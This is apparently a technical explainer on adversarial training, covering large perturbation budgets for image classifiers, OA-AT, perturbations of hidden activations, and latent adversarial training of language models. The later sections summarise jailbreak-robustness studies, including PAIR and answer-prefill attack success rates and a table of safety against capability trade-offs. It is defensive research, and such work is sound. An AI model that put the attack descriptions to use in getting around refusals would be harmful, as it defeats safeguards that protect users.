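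Whether a perturbation changes an image's true class depends on the image and the attacked network as well as the budget. Low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. Attacks on a robust network tend to add features of another class, while attacks on an ordinary network mostly leave the picture recognisable. As training makes the network more robust, the conflict between the perturbed images and their original labels therefore gets worse.

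Addepalli and colleagues trained networks with four existing methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. AWP adds a step to TRADES that perturbs the weights to raise the loss before each update. FAT stops an attack once the network has misclassified the image a set number of times. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
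|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 |

Every method loses clean accuracy at the larger budget, but none comes close to the 10% that a constant prediction would score. PGD training gains 11 points of robust accuracy at 16/255 but loses 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES and AWP get worse even at the budget they were trained for. Conflicting labels can't fully explain this decline, since PGD training improves despite the same conflict.

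Optimisation difficulty may also be a cause. Addepalli and colleagues cite work by Shaeiri and colleagues, who found that the loss saturates very early in training at large budgets. Their remedy was to train at 8/255 and then fine-tune at 16/255 for only five epochs.

An older objection, from Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, is that using one budget for every image ignores how far each example is from the decision boundary, a distance that changes as the network learns. They suspected that this might limit adversarial training to small perturbations. FAT partly addresses the problem by stopping attacks early, and it has the smallest loss of accuracy at 8/255 in the table.

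### Making training work at 16/255

The method that Addepalli and colleagues propose, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), lets the network change its answer when the picture changes. It starts with a budget of 4/255, which rises to 16/255 by the end of training. Up to 12/255, training is a modified form of AWP. After that, it alternates between two kinds of update:

- In one, the attack searches a budget of at least 16/255 and then projects the result back to the current budget. The target is a mixture of the network's prediction on the clean image and its prediction on the more heavily attacked one, so the network does not have to keep calling a deer-like image a frog.
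- In the other, the attack maximises the loss minus a learned measure of how different the two images look. This favours perturbations that leave the label intact, and the target is the clean prediction.

A ResNet-18 trained with OA-AT had 80.24% clean accuracy, 50.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.73% under GAMA at 16/255. The same network trained with AWP at 8/255 had about the same clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack was one point lower at 8/255 and three points lower at 16/255. On a larger network, again with equal clean accuracy, OA-AT outperformed AWP by 1.9 points under AutoAttack at 8/255 and by 3.5 points at 16/255.

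PGD training at 16/255 is still more robust than OA-AT to arbitrary attacks of that size, with 26.73% robust accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues would reply that some of those attacks change the true label and shouldn't count. They prefer to test at 16/255 with gradient-free attacks, which mostly preserve the label. But PGD training still scores slightly higher under one of these, Square Attack (32.25% against 31.16%). OA-AT's advantage is that it gains 15 points of clean accuracy while losing very little robustness at 16/255.

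Changes other than the handling of labels also account for most of the improvement over AWP trained at 16/255. Without the two label-aware components, but with the rising budget and other changes, the network had 77.16% clean accuracy and 24.93% under GAMA at 16/255, compared with 71.63% and 15.92% for AWP. Restoring the two components raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy under GAMA by 2.2 points. Label conflict seems to be a real but secondary part of the problem at this budget.

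In the 2026 tests by Teymourian and colleagues, even the single-step methods that avoided collapse at a budget of 16/255 still had much lower clean accuracy than at smaller budgets.

### Small attacks on hidden activations

An attacker can also perturb a network's hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For small perturbations, Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, derive the same kind of penalty as for inputs. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of layer $k$, and let $\eta_k$ be the largest permitted change to any one of them. Perturbing several layers at once by $\delta_k=\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)$ raises the loss, to first order, by

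$$\sum_k g_k\cdot\delta_k=\sum_k\eta_k\,\|g_k\|_1$$

Layer 0 is the input, so the sum includes the ordinary gradient-norm penalty. The other terms need almost no extra computation, because backpropagation to the input already computes every $g_k$. The sum omits interactions between layers. A perturbation at an early layer changes the activations and gradients at later ones, which contributes second-order terms such as $\eta_1\eta_2$.

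Park and Lee perturb the input and two hidden layers of a wide ResNet, each by 8/255, and report that their method outperforms most other fast forms of adversarial training under AutoAttack. They approximate the curvature by $g_kg_k^\top$ and argue from this that small feature gradients also keep the loss close to linear. The approximation is doubtful for confident predictions, because the true curvature can then be far larger than $g_kg_k^\top$, as it is in logistic regression.

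Using the same 8/255 for every layer is also a problem because activations have no fixed range, and whether a budget is small depends on their size. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves all outputs unchanged. But the activations in between become ten times as large and the gradient with respect to them ten times as small, so the penalty on that layer falls tenfold.

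### Latent adversarial training of language models

Language models are the main setting for larger attacks on activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. They use PGD to search for perturbations that make the model comply with a harmful request, then train the model to refuse despite them. They typically attack four layers, each with its own $\ell_2$ budget, which they choose by trying several values.

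After refusal training alone, PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful prompt, succeeded against Llama-3-8B 14.3% of the time, and attacks that write the start of the model's answer succeeded 13.5% of the time. Adding attacks on the embeddings and the residual stream to the training lowered these rates to 3.3% and 6.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

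Even a tiny budget would not give exactly a gradient-norm penalty here, because the attacker and the model optimise different losses. Let $a$ be the activation gradient of the loss that the attacker minimises, and $d$ that of the training loss. A small attack moves along $-a$ and raises the training loss by

$$-\varepsilon\,\frac{a\cdot d}{\|a\|_2}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|d\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only if $d$ points exactly opposite to $a$.

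*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses latent adversarial training as a baseline. The attacker maximises the training loss itself, so the small-budget penalty is an ordinary gradient norm. The attack takes 16 PGD steps, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 6.0 at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after training, with safety measured under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

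| Model | Safety | Instruction following | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

The same nominal budget of 6.0 nearly ruined Llama and barely affected Qwen. One possible reason is that 6.0 is a much larger fraction of a typical activation's size in some models than in others. If an attack can move a harmful prompt's activations onto those of a harmless one, the model has to refuse both, which would be the counterpart of a constant prediction. But the training loss also rewards making harmful answers less likely without limit, and that alone could damage fluency.

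The limit of 6.0 is hard to interpret without the activation norms at the attacked layers, which would also help to separate these explanations. The attack may not even reach that limit. If it starts at zero and uses an optimiser such as Adam, 16 steps at the stated learning rate of 0.001 would move each coordinate by about 0.016. Over the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama activation, this gives a perturbation of length about 1.

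These experiments compare latent adversarial training with other defences, not with a penalty on activation gradients, so they don't test the penalty approximation either. A direct test would be to compare the rise in loss under attack with $\varepsilon\|g_k\|_2$ at each layer as the budget grows, and then train a model on the penalty alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues also question whether a plain norm suits activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. In one experiment they set the budget in whitened coordinates, which rescale each principal direction to have equal variance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the small-budget penalty for an attacker who maximises the training loss becomes

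$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{g_k^\top\Sigma\,g_k}$$

This is $\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation of the linearised loss over the natural variation in activations, and rescaling a layer doesn't change it. In one test, which trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books and also used low-rank weight updates, the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.
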